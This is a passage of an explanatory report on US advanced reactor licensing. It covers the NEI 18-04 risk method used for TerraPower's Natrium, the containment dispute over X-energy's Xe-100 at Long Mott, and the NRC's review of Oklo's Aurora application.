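The ACRS valued Hermes as "a scaled demonstration plant", Nuclear Engineering International reported. Running it should provide measurements of salt chemistry, tritium and natural circulation that no laboratory can fully reproduce. It will provide less evidence about ageing, because it should run for only a few years. Under neutron bombardment, graphite first shrinks and later swells past its original size, and hot steel slowly deforms. A commercial plant would have to manage both effects for decades or replace the affected parts.

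## TerraPower's Natrium at Kemmerer: sorting events by frequency and consequence

Throughout its application for Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, TerraPower relied on estimates of how often accidents would happen. Kairos did not need such estimates for Hermes because it assumed one severe accident. TerraPower used a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to decide which accidents to analyse, which equipment had to be safety-related and how well the barriers had to hold radioactive material. In March 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for the plant, which has no conventional containment building, but left several difficult questions about the core, the sodium and the barriers for the operating licence.

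TerraPower followed NEI 18-04, guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. NEI (2019) first published it in April 2019, and the NRC endorsed a revised version the next year in Regulatory Guide 1.233. Kemmerer is the first power reactor application to use its method, and Part 53 contains similar ideas.

### A dose target for each frequency

The designer groups the PRA's accident sequences into families that start in a similar way, challenge the same safety functions and end in a similar release. It estimates a frequency for each family and a dose, which it calculates over 30 days at the edge of the land the owner controls around the reactor. The frequency decides the category:

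- **Anticipated operational occurrences** happen at least once in 100 years (above 1E-2 per plant-year), so the owner should expect them during the plant's life.
- **Design basis events** have frequencies between 1E-4 and 1E-2.
- **Beyond design basis events** have frequencies between 5E-7 and 1E-4.

The designer then plots each family against a target line that joins five points. *Automated F-C Curve Generation* (Lee, Jin and Heo, 2026) lists the regulatory basis of each point.

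| Frequency per plant-year | Target dose | Basis | Frequency × dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 rem | Annual exposure limit for the public | 0.1 |
| 1E-1 | 1 rem | Same risk as the point above | 0.1 |
| 1E-2 | 1 rem | EPA protective action guide | 0.01 |
| 1E-4 | 25 rem | Dose limit for design basis accidents | 0.0025 |
| 5E-7 | 750 rem | NRC safety goal for early deaths | 0.0004 |

The last column shows that the tolerated risk shrinks as accidents get worse. Between the points, the line is straight on logarithmic scales. For an event of frequency f, the target dose D in rem is:

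Design basis events: D = (0.01 / f)^0.70

Beyond design basis events: D = 25 × (0.0001 / f)^0.64

The target is therefore 5 rem for an event that happens once in 1,000 years and about 110 rem for one that happens once in 100,000 years.

NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) stresses that the line is not a regulatory limit and that 5E-7 is not a hard cutoff. Rarer sequences stay in the PRA, and the designer checks them for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse. If the uncertainty range for an event's frequency crosses a boundary between categories, the designer evaluates the event in both.

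NuScale's emergency planning method screened each sequence in each module separately, which could hide accumulated risk. Under NEI 18-04, the designer counts events for the whole plant and adds up the sequences in each family. NEI 18-04 also sets three limits on the plant's total risk. Releases that exceed 0.1 rem at the boundary should happen less than once a year in total. The average person's risk of early death within a mile must stay below 5E-7 a year, and the risk of fatal cancer within ten miles must stay below 2E-6 a year.

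### Three classes of equipment

The designer uses the same graph to sort the plant's equipment.

- **Safety-related** equipment is the set the designer selects to keep every design basis event within the target. It also includes whatever stops an accident of more than 25 rem from becoming frequent enough to count as a design basis event.
- **Non-safety-related equipment with special treatment** covers other systems that the plant needs to stay within the target, that affect its total risk significantly, or that provide a necessary layer of defence. The designer sets reliability and performance requirements for them.
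- **Non-safety-related equipment with no special treatment** is everything else.

The middle class resembles the AP1000's important backups.

For each design basis event, the designer also repeats the analysis with cautious assumptions and only the safety-related equipment working. The 95th percentile dose must stay within 25 rem. Light-water applicants must assume one additional failure in this kind of analysis, which is why the NRC's treatment of check valves mattered so much for the AP600. The NRC staff dropped the single-failure requirement for designers who follow all of NEI 18-04, because the PRA already considers combinations of failures.

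### An invented example

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. A powered backup is then supposed to start, but it fails once in 100 demands. A passive air-cooling system runs all the time and fails once in 10,000 demands. If either system works, almost no radioactive material escapes. If both fail, the dose at the boundary is 200 rem. Suppose also that the failures are independent and the numbers are exact.

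| Systems in the plant | What must fail | Frequency per year | Target dose | Result for a 200 rem accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Both | 0.05 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 5E-8 | None; too rare | Kept only for the cliff-edge check |
| Powered backup only | The backup | 0.05 × 1/100 = 5E-4 | 8 rem | Far outside the target |
| Passive system only | The passive system | 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5E-6 | About 170 rem | Slightly outside |

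Without the passive system, the plant misses the target by a factor of 25. The passive system is also the only one left to cool the core when the powered backup fails, which is a design basis event. The designer therefore has to make the passive system safety-related. The powered backup doesn't have to be safety-related, but the plant misses the target without it, so it goes into the middle class.

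Without the passive system, the designer would have to make the powered one safety-related and improve it until it failed no more than about once in 13,000 demands. That would probably require several independent trains, each with safety-grade power, which the owner can avoid because the regulator credits the passive system.

The credit depends heavily on the figure of one failure in 10,000 demands. If the passive system actually failed once in 100 demands, both systems would fail together at a frequency of 5E-6, and the plant would miss the target. The AP1000 review showed that such figures are hard to establish for natural circulation.

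### Checking for reliance on one system

A plant could meet every numerical target and still depend on one very reliable system. The designer therefore convenes a panel of its own experts to review defence in depth. The panel considers five layers of defence: preventing disturbances, returning the plant to normal, controlling design basis events, retaining radioactive material if those controls fail, and protecting the public.

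For each event, the panel looks for at least two independent features and asks whether the plant relies too much on any one of them. It can call for design changes, more testing or a higher equipment class. If the passive system in the example failed only once in 100,000 demands, the plant would meet the target without the powered backup. The panel could still put the backup in the middle class to avoid relying on the passive system alone.

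NEI acknowledged that defence in depth had no formal definition that allowed an objective test. The result therefore depends on the judgement of a panel that works for the designer, and on how closely the NRC examines that judgement.

### What TerraPower claims for Natrium

Natrium will produce 840 MW of heat, 24 times as much as Hermes, and will normally generate 336 MW of electricity. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, a letter of 16 November 2025, describes the features that the safety case relies on.

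The core sits in a pool of liquid sodium at close to atmospheric pressure. Sodium boils at about 880 °C, far above the pool's operating temperature. All the pipes enter the vessel above the sodium surface, so a broken pipe cannot drain the pool from below. A second vessel surrounds the first.

**Reactivity feedback.** As the core heats up, the metal fuel grows longer and the plate that holds the fuel assemblies expands, moving them apart. More neutrons escape, and the hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting. Power falls until the core produces only as much heat as the plant can remove.

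Two groups of control rods, each of a different design, shut down the reactor by dropping under gravity when a trip signal cuts power to their release valves. Motors also drive the rods into the core in case some fail to release.

**Air cooling.** Outside air always flows past the reactor vessel by natural circulation, removing heat. A second system removes heat from the intermediate sodium loop, with or without electric power. One hour after shutdown, the reactor's decay heat is about 9 MW by the Way-Wigner formula.

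Natrium uses functional containment, in which a safety-related boundary around the core and its sodium must keep releases within the regulatory limits by itself. Further barriers, some of them not safety-related, enclose that boundary. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that the design differs from earlier sodium reactors mainly in permitting higher leak rates and giving some outer components a lower safety class.

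TerraPower also put the turbine and steam equipment in a separate "energy island". Sodium from the reactor heats molten salt, which carries the heat to the island and is stored in tanks, so the plant can supply up to 500 MW of electricity for a time. TerraPower classed all of the island's equipment as non-safety because faults there should not affect the reactor.

### The 1986 tests at EBR-II

The best-known evidence for this kind of feedback comes from the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, a sodium-cooled pool reactor with metal fuel. On 3 April 1986, operators disabled the automatic shutdown and ran two tests starting at full power, about 62 MW thermal.

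In the morning, the operators switched off the pumps that moved sodium through the core. Sodium normally left the core at about 470 °C. The hottest sodium briefly reached roughly 700 °C, still well below boiling, before the core expanded and the power fell to the level of decay heat. Natural circulation then cooled the fuel. In the afternoon, they stopped removing heat from the sodium pool. The sodium entering the core warmed by a few tens of degrees, which shut down the chain reaction. Neither test damaged the fuel, and the reactor went back into service.

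The tests show that a real reactor can survive either failure without control rods or operator action. They support Natrium's basic design, which has the same coolant and pool layout and similar fuel. But Natrium's core will be more than 13 times as powerful, and its feedback depends on its own dimensions and how its fuel assemblies bend. In a larger core, a smaller share of neutrons escapes through the sides, so expansion may reduce the power less.

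TerraPower's preliminary results are less favourable than those from EBR-II. If Natrium lost power to its main pumps and failed to shut down, the company would expect some fuel rods to fail and release the gas inside them. The feedback should still prevent the fuel from melting and the sodium from boiling.

The EBR-II tests also did not cover a seized pump, which stops the flow much faster than the gradual pump slowdown they used. If Natrium failed to shut down after both its pumps seized or several control rods withdrew at once, fuel could melt or sodium could boil. TerraPower plans to let enough sodium bypass a seized pump to establish natural circulation, and to use an interlock against multiple rod withdrawals.

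The evidence is also old. Roberts pointed out in *ACRS Subcommittee Review of Kemmerer Construction Permit Application* that most American experience with sodium reactors is more than 30 years old.

### What the advisory committee accepted for now

The committee supported the construction permit and considered TerraPower's use of the new method acceptable "at this stage of licensing". It praised the company's systematic check of each group of events against the layers of defence. But it identified a lot of work that TerraPower still has to do, much of it on the core.

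Designers of earlier sodium reactors had to consider a "hypothetical core disruptive accident", in which fuel melts or moves into a tighter arrangement and the power surges. The surge could force sodium out of the vessel and into the containment. TerraPower leaves this accident out of its design analysis because it considers the accident too improbable to be credible, which it says it will prove in the operating licence application. It argues that the plant's features make melting extremely unlikely, and that melted metal fuel is less likely to cause a surge than the oxide fuel in some earlier reactors.

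That proof will depend on difficult calculations, because the feedback depends on how thousands of slightly hotter fuel rods push against each other and against the structure that holds them. The committee said TerraPower may need a three-dimensional model of the core's response instead of a simpler one that treats the core as a single point. It also asked the company to quantify how far the core is from net positive feedback, in which rising temperature would increase the power.

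The safety analysis assumes that only one control rod can withdraw by accident. That assumption depends on an interlock that prevents several rods from withdrawing, but the interlock is not classified as safety-related. TerraPower agreed to review the classification before it applies for an operating licence.

The committee also found the application unclear about how TerraPower evaluates accidents with frequencies below the 5E-7 cutoff. TerraPower replied that it would examine any scenario with a frequency of at least 1E-7 at 95% confidence, and any scenario with a dose above 1,000 rem, however rare. It had not yet found a scenario with doses high enough to need this extra evaluation, even among those in which the reactor fails to shut down. The committee expects to check that conclusion in the next review.

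### The staff's evaluation and the permit

The NRC staff began the formal review in May 2024 and aimed to finish by August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Final safety evaluation completed for Wyoming advanced reactor*. They completed the safety evaluation in November 2025, and the NRC announced on 1 December that the staff had found no safety reason to refuse the permit. The staff kept a small core team on the review and relied heavily on audits instead of long written exchanges. TerraPower had also consulted them extensively before applying.

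The Commission authorised the permit on 4 March 2026. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) explains that the Commission judged whether the staff's review was sufficient rather than repeating it, and that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design". Like Kairos, TerraPower had not asked the agency to approve any particular feature. The staff granted four exemptions, covering the enriched fuel and the rules on accidental chain reactions outside the core; the analysis of emergency core cooling; financial qualifications; and the use of NEI 18-04's equipment classes. The last was necessary because NEI 18-04 defines "safety-related" differently from the NRC's rules.

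The permit took effect on 9 March (NRC, *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit*, 2026), and construction was under way by late April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). The company expects to finish by 28 February 2031. Before it can operate the plant, it must resolve the questions about the core and several others.

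| Subject | What TerraPower still has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Passive cooling | That sodium and air circulate as predicted, and that nothing blocks the long air passages |
| Functional containment | That the barriers hold enough in the final accident analyses |
| Sodium fires | How fires would develop, and how the plant would detect and limit them, including while moving fuel from sodium to water |
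| Sodium and salt | That a leak in the heat exchanger cannot cause a significant reaction |
| Earthquakes | That pipes can flex between the reactor, which sits on isolating supports, and the fixed parts of the plant |
| Fuel and structures | The margin before fuel and steel cladding react to form a mixture that melts at a lower temperature |

The heat exchanger is one of the least mature parts of the design. The Commission required annual reports on the research into it, so the staff can spot problems before TerraPower applies for the operating licence.

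### The case for a containment building

The Union of Concerned Scientists has long criticised sodium reactors, and its physicist Edwin Lyman objects to building Natrium without a conventional containment. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. If the sodium boils in the core, it can raise the reactor's power, and Lyman fears that a rapid surge could destroy fuel and breach the vessel. He also argues that if the NRC later finds the functional containment inadequate, TerraPower could not realistically add a containment building to a finished plant.

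Nobody contested the permit at the NRC's hearing, so the staff and TerraPower did not have to answer Lyman there. Their positions on most of his points appear in the review documents.

TerraPower uses a salt system to keep the steam equipment, and therefore water, away from the sodium. The advisory committee agreed that this nearly eliminates the risk of sodium and water meeting there. But sodium can also react with the salt, and this hazard is less familiar than the one it replaces. The Commission called it one of the greatest areas of uncertainty about the plant's hazards.

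TerraPower cites two features of Natrium's fuel that make a severe power surge less likely. The fuel contains no added plutonium, which reduces the rise in power if sodium boils, and it is metal, which stores less heat than oxide fuel, so less heat could pass suddenly into the coolant. The size of the reduction in likelihood depends on core calculations that TerraPower has yet to finish.

TerraPower says the containment barriers it chose meet the dose limits for the accidents it analysed. The committee added that low pressure leaves little to drive radioactive material out, and it expected the design's other improvements to reduce overall risk despite the looser barriers. The pressure argument is convincing for an ordinary leak but much less so for the accidents that worry Lyman, because a power surge or a large sodium fire would create its own heat and pressure.

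The two sides therefore differ mainly about whether a designer may leave core disruption out of the containment's design because a PRA shows it to be very rare. If a designer follows NEI 18-04, the staff accept the doses calculated for design basis accidents, so TerraPower does not have to assume the badly damaged core that applicants have traditionally assumed. The containment then gives less of the protection against a mistake in the PRA that a traditional containment was partly meant to provide.

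Lyman's point about timing is also hard to answer. The NRC staff said they would monitor design changes during construction and consider a permit amendment if TerraPower changed its main design criteria or lowered the safety class of equipment. The NRC can also refuse the operating licence. But by the time the NRC reviews the final analysis of core disruption, TerraPower may have built much of the plant, and stronger barriers would cost far more than at the design stage.

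## X-energy's Xe-100 at Long Mott: a gas-cooled plant with no conventional containment

Lyman makes the same objection to the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor that also has no conventional containment. The American company X-energy designed it, and Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, wants to build four at Dow's Seadrift site in Texas. A local group took the objection to the NRC's judges, who rejected its arguments about containment largely because of how the group had written them, so no hearing examined how hot the fuel could get. The NRC then issued the construction permit on 9 November 2026, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026).

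### Helium, graphite and a tall core

Each reactor will produce 200 MW of heat and 80 MW of electricity, and the plant will also supply steam to Dow's factory. Helium cools a bed of about 220,000 graphite pebbles, which contain TRISO particles like those in Hermes. Helium does not boil, burn or react with the fuel. But it is under high pressure, unlike the salt in Hermes or the sodium in Natrium, so it would rush out of a broken pipe. The core would then have to lose its decay heat with almost no coolant.

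The chain reaction weakens as the core warms up, and graphite absorbs the initial decay heat. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 200 MW reactor that has run for a year releases about 10 gigajoules in the first hour after shutdown. The pebbles contain roughly 44 tonnes of graphite, so this heat would warm them by about 125 °C if none escaped. Over a full day, the rise would be about 1,400 °C, so the graphite can delay overheating but cannot prevent it alone.

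The rest of the heat has to travel from pebble to pebble, through a graphite reflector to the steel vessel, and then by radiation to cooled surfaces around the vessel. For a cylinder that produces heat evenly, the temperature difference between the centre and the edge is:

ΔT = Q / (4π × k × H)

Q is the heat produced, H is the height of the core, and k describes how well the pebble bed conducts heat. After a day, Q is about 0.94 MW. With a height of 9 m and an illustrative k of 15 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 550 °C hotter than the edge. The formula assumes a steady flow of heat, so the result is only a rough guide.

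The core's width does not appear in the formula because a wider core has a longer path to the edge but spreads the same heat more thinly, and the two effects cancel. Halving the core's height, however, would double the difference to 1,100 °C. By the same reasoning, a 3,400 MW core would have to be about 150 m tall to cool itself this well, which is why developers of these plants build several small reactors instead of one large one.

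The Xe-100's core also has a low power density, about 5 MW per cubic metre, roughly a twentieth of a pressurised water reactor's, so there is much more material to absorb each unit of heat.

The estimate is sensitive to the bed's thermal conductivity, k, which changes with temperature and falls as neutrons damage the graphite. If k is 25% lower than assumed, the temperature difference rises from 550 °C to about 740 °C.

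### A building that lets the gas out

The NRC's project page, *Long Mott Energy, LLC*, describes a functional containment made up of the fuel kernel, its coatings, the graphite around the particles and the boundary that holds the helium. It does not include the reactor building. If an accident starts with a large break in the helium boundary, the plant depends on the fuel to contain radioactive material.

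The NRC first considered this idea in the 1980s, when the Department of Energy proposed a plant with four 350 MW-thermal gas-cooled modules. Its designers wanted the building to vent escaping helium. They reasoned that the first rush would carry little radioactive material because the fuel would not have heated up yet. The fuel would be hottest a day or more later, when little pressure remained to push anything out. A sealed building would have to withstand the helium's pressure, and any gas it trapped could later drive out radioactive material.

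In a 1989 draft evaluation, NUREG-1338, the NRC staff treated the missing containment as a policy question for the Commission. In 1993 the Commission agreed to judge advanced designs by how well their containment performed, rather than relying only on detailed rules for the structure. The review ended in 1995 without a licence application, so the NRC never had to apply this approach to an actual plant. The 2018 functional containment policy developed the same approach further.

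General Atomics, which had worked on the earlier design, kept recommending a vented building. Its *Reactor Containment, Embedment Depth, and Building Functions Study*, written for a later government project, also considered accidents in which a large amount of air enters the reactor. Venting makes such accidents more important because, once helium has escaped from the building, air can enter the reactor through the break, where it would react with hot graphite.

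### Tests on real reactors

Engineers have tested this kind of cooling on two pebble-bed reactors. The AVR, a 46 MW (thermal) German reactor, ran from 1967 to 1988. In 1970 its operators stopped the helium circulators while holding the control rods out, and the reactor shut down as its core warmed. In 1988 they simulated a loss of coolant by lowering the helium pressure before the test and running the reactor at low power to imitate decay heat. The core cooled without forced flow.

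Parts of the AVR's core also ran much hotter in normal operation than calculations had predicted. Thermometers are hard to place in a moving bed of pebbles, so in 1986 the operators added pebbles containing wires that melt at known temperatures. Some of these pebbles passed through regions hotter than 1,280 °C.

The larger tests were at China's HTR-PM, a plant with two pebble-bed reactors rated at 250 MW thermal each. Engineers cut off the powered cooling to one reactor on 13 August 2023 and to the other on 1 September, each while it was running at 200 MW. No emergency cooling system operated. Temperatures in the structures around the core settled within about a day and a half, and natural processes removed the decay heat.

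This is good evidence for the Xe-100, which has the same thermal power as each reactor in the tests. But the HTR-PM's core is taller, at about 11 m, so each metre of the Xe-100's core will produce roughly a fifth more heat. The Chinese reactors were still being commissioned and were running at 80% of their rated power. More importantly, the helium stayed in the system under pressure. Dense helium circulates naturally and spreads heat through the core, so the tests were easier on the fuel than a large pipe break would be. The engineers measured temperatures around the pebbles, not inside them, so they needed calculations to estimate how hot the fuel became.

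### What Waterkeeper argued

San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a group that works to protect local waterways, asked for a hearing in August 2025. Its expert, Lyman, said that after a loss of helium the reactor would approach 2,000 °C and stay above 1,800 °C for some time. Tests had shown TRISO fuel to be stable only up to 1,600 °C, he said, and at 1,800 °C particle failures could increase tenfold or more.

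Designers of modular gas reactors generally aim to keep the fuel below about 1,600 °C in this accident, so the two sides differ by several hundred degrees. By the rough formula above, a modest change in conductivity can account for a good part of that gap, but this does not show which side is right. A tenfold increase in failures would matter less if the safety analysis already assumed many defective particles, as Kairos did for Hermes. However, at these temperatures caesium also passes more quickly through intact coatings.

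In its *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026), issued on 22 January, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board found the containment arguments inadmissible without deciding this question.

| Waterkeeper's argument | Why the board rejected it |
| --- | --- |
| The barriers do not meet the NRC's model design criterion for modular gas reactors | Long Mott Energy had proposed its own criterion, which the petition never mentioned |
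| The application misses the minimum criteria for functional containment | The petition identified no regulation as their source, only staff guidance, which is not binding |
| The rules require the company to assume a major core melt, and only a leak-tight building would keep doses within limits | The company had requested a partial exemption, and the petition did not address its reasons |
| There is no schedule for testing the fuel | The company added one in September 2025 |
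| The tests cannot be finished before construction ends in 2033 | This was speculation, even though earlier tests in Idaho took ten years |
| The company must test fuel from the commercial factory, which does not exist yet | The petition did not explain why a rule about the plant's own parts would require this |

At this stage, an opponent must identify a specific fault in the application but does not have to prove its case. The petition's containment argument cited the application only twice. The NRC staff at first thought a narrow part of the argument was admissible, but changed their position after the company supplied the fuel schedule.

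The company's exemption request was central to the dispute because it concerned the traditional assumption that applicants make of a badly damaged core. The company had some reason to ask for a different assumption, since a gas reactor's graphite does not melt as a water reactor's fuel does. Waterkeeper's petition asserted only that an exemption would create undue risk. It could have argued that the traditional assumption should apply to the Xe-100 until tests confirm its fuel temperatures.

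### Asking for fewer people to have a say

Long Mott Energy also used the reactor's safety features to argue that Waterkeeper had no right to a hearing. The NRC presumes that anyone living within 50 miles of a proposed power reactor could suffer harm and may therefore challenge it. Four Waterkeeper members lived within that distance, one less than four miles away. The company replied that the reactor's passive features prevent a core melt, so a presumption based on large water-cooled reactors should not apply.

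The board refused, saying it would take "significant bootstrapping" to rely on safety claims in an application that the NRC had not yet approved. Commission precedent required it to assume a release and ask who would be affected, without weighing how likely the release was. The judges also noted that the four reactors together, at 800 MW thermal, have about half the power of the smallest operating commercial reactor and 40 times that of the largest research reactor.

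The company's argument may do better in future. If the NRC accepts that accidents at such plants have little effect beyond the fence, it will have less reason for a 50-mile presumption. Opponents might then need technical evidence of harm just to be heard. The board warned that this could exclude members of the public and asked the Commission to consider the problem.

### How the challenge ended

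The board did admit one argument, about whether the company had shown that it could pay for the plant. According to a 14 August brief by Long Mott Energy (2026), the company then supplemented its application, and the board dismissed the financial claims as moot and ended the case in June.

The board had also rejected a revised argument about fuel testing, partly because Waterkeeper relied on Lyman's original declaration, written before the company published its test schedule. It rejected a new argument about floods because Waterkeeper did not claim that any flood could exceed the plant's design height of 46.49 feet, which the company had based on a hurricane storm surge. Waterkeeper had only criticised the analysis of other floods. In July, Waterkeeper asked the Commission to review these rulings, and the company opposed the request.

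### What the NRC accepted

The NRC staff finished their safety review on 30 October 2026. In the *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026), they concluded from the preliminary design that there was "reasonable assurance" the final design would have an adequate safety margin. They also accepted some departures from NRC guidance. The ACRS had reported to the Commission on 16 October, after reviewing only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" in the safety case.

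The permit does not require the fuel tests to be finished. Long Mott Energy plans to complete them by 2030, three years before its latest date for finishing construction. NRC rules allow this delay if the applicant describes the research and shows that it will resolve the safety questions in time.

**Source term.** The main severe accident in the company's environmental analysis is a large loss of helium pressure, with a release frequency of 1.85E-5 per plant-year, or about once in 54,000 years. The *Environmental Report* assumes that only safety-related systems are available and uses a cautious figure for fuel that has already failed. Under the NEI 18-04 method that TerraPower used, the target dose at this frequency is about 74 rem. Even divided equally among the four reactors, the frequency is 46 times the cutoff in NuScale's emergency planning method. The accident is therefore too frequent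 to exclude from the analysis, so the company has to show that the fuel would retain nearly all its radioactive material.

Hot graphite can burn in air and produce carbon monoxide, the hazard Rempe raised for Hermes. The water in the Xe-100's steam generators is at higher pressure than the helium, so if a tube breaks, water can enter the core, react with the graphite and strengthen the chain reaction by slowing neutrons. The company's final analysis of both hazards belongs in its application for an operating licence.

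The company expects the plant to need an emergency zone of only 400 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Long Mott Energy told the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board that there would be no plume zone, which probably means none beyond the land it controls. The board noted that NRC staff had already given preliminary approval to a similar quarter-mile zone for Natrium.

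Small size explains only part of the reduction. If the same share of radioactive material escaped as at a large plant, the rule of thumb applied earlier to NuScale would give a zone of about 1.5 miles for a single 200 MW module and 3.8 miles for all four. For a quarter-mile zone, that share would have to be about 15 times smaller for one module or 60 times smaller for all four.

Dow's factory next door creates additional hazards. The staff's evaluation has separate sections on explosions, burning vapour clouds and toxic materials from nearby facilities.

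### A permit on schedule

The NRC accepted the application for review in May 2025 and issued the permit just under 18 months later. The permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. X-energy had been discussing the design with the agency since 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026).

In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) said the NRC had met its schedule only by postponing critical safety questions, and that the fuel's ability to contain radioactive material in severe accidents "has never been demonstrated". The second claim is too strong for the fuel particles, given the Idaho heating tests, but it is fair for a complete reactor, since neither the AVR nor the HTR-PM tests combined a real loss of helium at full power with hot fuel and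 incoming air.

Dow has not yet decided whether to build the plant. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and says construction could begin later this decade. If construction starts before the fuel tests end in 2030, Dow risks finding out too late that the plant needs a containment building, the same risk Lyman described at Natrium.

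## Oklo's Aurora: a claim of inherent safety refused for lack of evidence

TerraPower and Long Mott Energy could leave difficult proof for later because they asked only for construction permits. Oklo, a Californian start-up, instead applied in March 2020 for a combined licence to build and operate a very small reactor, the Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory. It argued that no credible accident at the reactor would release radioactive material. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application without deciding whether the reactor was safe, because Oklo had not supplied enough information to review.

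### A reactor smaller than one fuel assembly

The Aurora would have produced 4 MW of heat and about 1.5 MW of electricity. According to Oklo's *Final Safety Analysis Report* (2020), a single fuel assembly at Diablo Canyon, a large Californian plant, produces about four times as much power as the whole Aurora core. In the design, the metal fuel sits in 114 steel cells, each with a heat pipe. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, carrying heat away without a pump. Any one of three rods can shut down the reactor.

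If the power equipment stopped taking heat from the pipes, the heat would spread through the surrounding metal and pass into the air. Oklo put the decay heat at 153 kW after 30 seconds, 65 kW after half an hour and 21 kW after a day. The Way-Wigner formula gives 19 to 23 kW after a day, depending on how long the reactor has run, so the figures are plausible. They add up to about 2.5 gigajoules in the first day. If 30 tonnes of steel absorbed all of that, it would warm by:

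ΔT = 2.5 × 10⁹ J / (30,000 kg × 500 J/kg°C) ≈ 170 °C

The fuel starts to melt at about 1,200 °C. Passive removal of decay heat was therefore the strongest part of Oklo's case.

### One accident and no release

Oklo based its safety case on a "maximum credible accident", which it chose in four steps:

1. Compile events from water-cooled reactors, metal-fuelled fast reactors and earlier heat-pipe designs, and drop those that cannot apply. The Aurora has no backup sodium tank, for instance, so no such tank can catch fire.
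2. Drop events that are not "mechanistically possible" or that need more than one initiating event.
3. Sort the rest into groups with similar physics.
4. Analyse the worst event in the most challenging groups and pick the one that is hardest on the reactor.

The resulting scenario is a complete loss of normal heat removal in which one of the three rods also fails to drop. In Oklo's *Aurora Maximum Credible Accident* (2020), a set of slides for a meeting with the NRC, the reactor stays hotter than normal for more than 17 hours, but the fuel is undamaged and releases nothing.

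The method avoids estimating how often accidents happen. Oklo argued that a new kind of reactor lacks the thousands of reactor-years of data that make such estimates reliable for water-cooled plants. The method also kept the application short. The accident analysis is 78 pages long and the fire protection section is five, and the last of the 24 chapters, a summary of the PRA, starts on page 465.

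Oklo wanted a great deal of credit in return. It proposed an emergency planning zone that ended at the walls of the reactor building. "Onsite monitors" would replace licensed operators, and their only control over the reactor would be to shut it down. Oklo sought exemptions from the cybersecurity rules and from the requirement to assume a release of fission products. It also classed no equipment as safety-related.

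### A review in two steps

The NRC staff found large gaps when they checked whether the application was complete. They would normally have listed the gaps and given Oklo up to about six months to fill them before accepting it. Instead, they accepted the application in June 2020, saying that allowing innovation in advanced reactors was in the national interest, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review*.

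The staff planned to spend the first five months on four subjects: the maximum credible accident, the classification of equipment, quality assurance, and which regulations applied. They would then schedule the full review, and they still aimed to finish within 36 months. By November they had settled only which regulations applied. They merged quality assurance into equipment classification and extended the five-month step for the two remaining subjects.

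### The choice of accident

The staff wanted proof that Oklo had searched thoroughly for hazards, including those during startup and shutdown. Oklo (2020) referred them to a summary of its method and a spreadsheet of events that it had already shared, and did not change the application. In NRC's *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review* (2020), the staff again asked for a systematic search and named methods that Oklo could use. In one of these, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. A list of hazards taken from other reactors can miss those unique to a new one. The ACRS had made much the same recommendation in October 2020, eight months after its members raised the boron problem at NuScale.

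The staff also wanted to know how Oklo had decided that a failure was not "mechanistically possible", and why it considered only sequences that start with a single event. Oklo had excluded an important accident, in which the reactor loses its normal cooling and also fails to shut down, because it considered the shutdown system very reliable. But that system inferred the fuel's temperature from sensors at the cold ends of the heat pipes rather than measuring it directly.

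The staff told Oklo it could resolve this by demonstrating that the measurement worked, adding a different kind of sensor, or analysing the accident. Oklo chose the first. It cited KRUSTY, an experimental heat-pipe reactor in which similar sensors had responded quickly, and promised three tests with electrically heated mock fuel before startup. It also pointed out that 342 sensors would detect a loss of cooling. Having many sensors protects well against broken ones, but it does not help if the assumed relationship between heat-pipe and fuel temperatures is wrong, because all 342 depend on it. Oklo said it had shown the staff during an audit what the accident would look like, but it did not think regulators should require a plant to withstand it.

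### Whether the fuel would hold everything

Oklo assumed that the fuel itself would hold its fission products, so it took no credit for the steel cells around it. It explained that gas stays trapped in small bubbles until about 1% of the fuel's atoms have split, when the bubbles start to connect. The Aurora's fuel would stay below 1%. Oklo acknowledged that some fission products would escape from the fuel's surface, but neglected them because it considered their contribution small.

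The staff replied that published data from EBR-II, the Idaho reactor in the 1986 tests, appeared to show some gas release at 1% burnup. The disagreement was about a narrow range of burnup and probably a small amount of gas. But Oklo had assumed no release, and several of its exemption requests relied on that assumption. Its commitment on fuel quality also named only one critical characteristic, thermal conductivity. Conductivity helps keep the fuel cool but does not measure how well the fuel retains gas.

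### Why no equipment was safety-related

Oklo called a function or feature safety-related only if the plant needed it to meet the dose limit for siting. Oklo calculated that there would be no release, so nothing qualified. Yet its accident analysis assumed that at least one shutdown rod would drop. NRC's *Safety Classification of Structures Systems and Components* (2020) points out that the rods, and possibly other equipment, would be safety-related under existing definitions, so Oklo would need an exemption. Oklo's *Classification of Components for the Aurora* (2020) argued that the rules did not require the company to submit a classification of components.

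Oklo also did not commit to any industry codes for design or construction, or make any design commitments for the systems that provided defence in depth. It relied instead on "programmatic controls", such as quality assurance, tests before startup and operating limits. These controls can show that a company built what it designed, but they don't show in advance that the design is adequate.

### The second attempt and the denial

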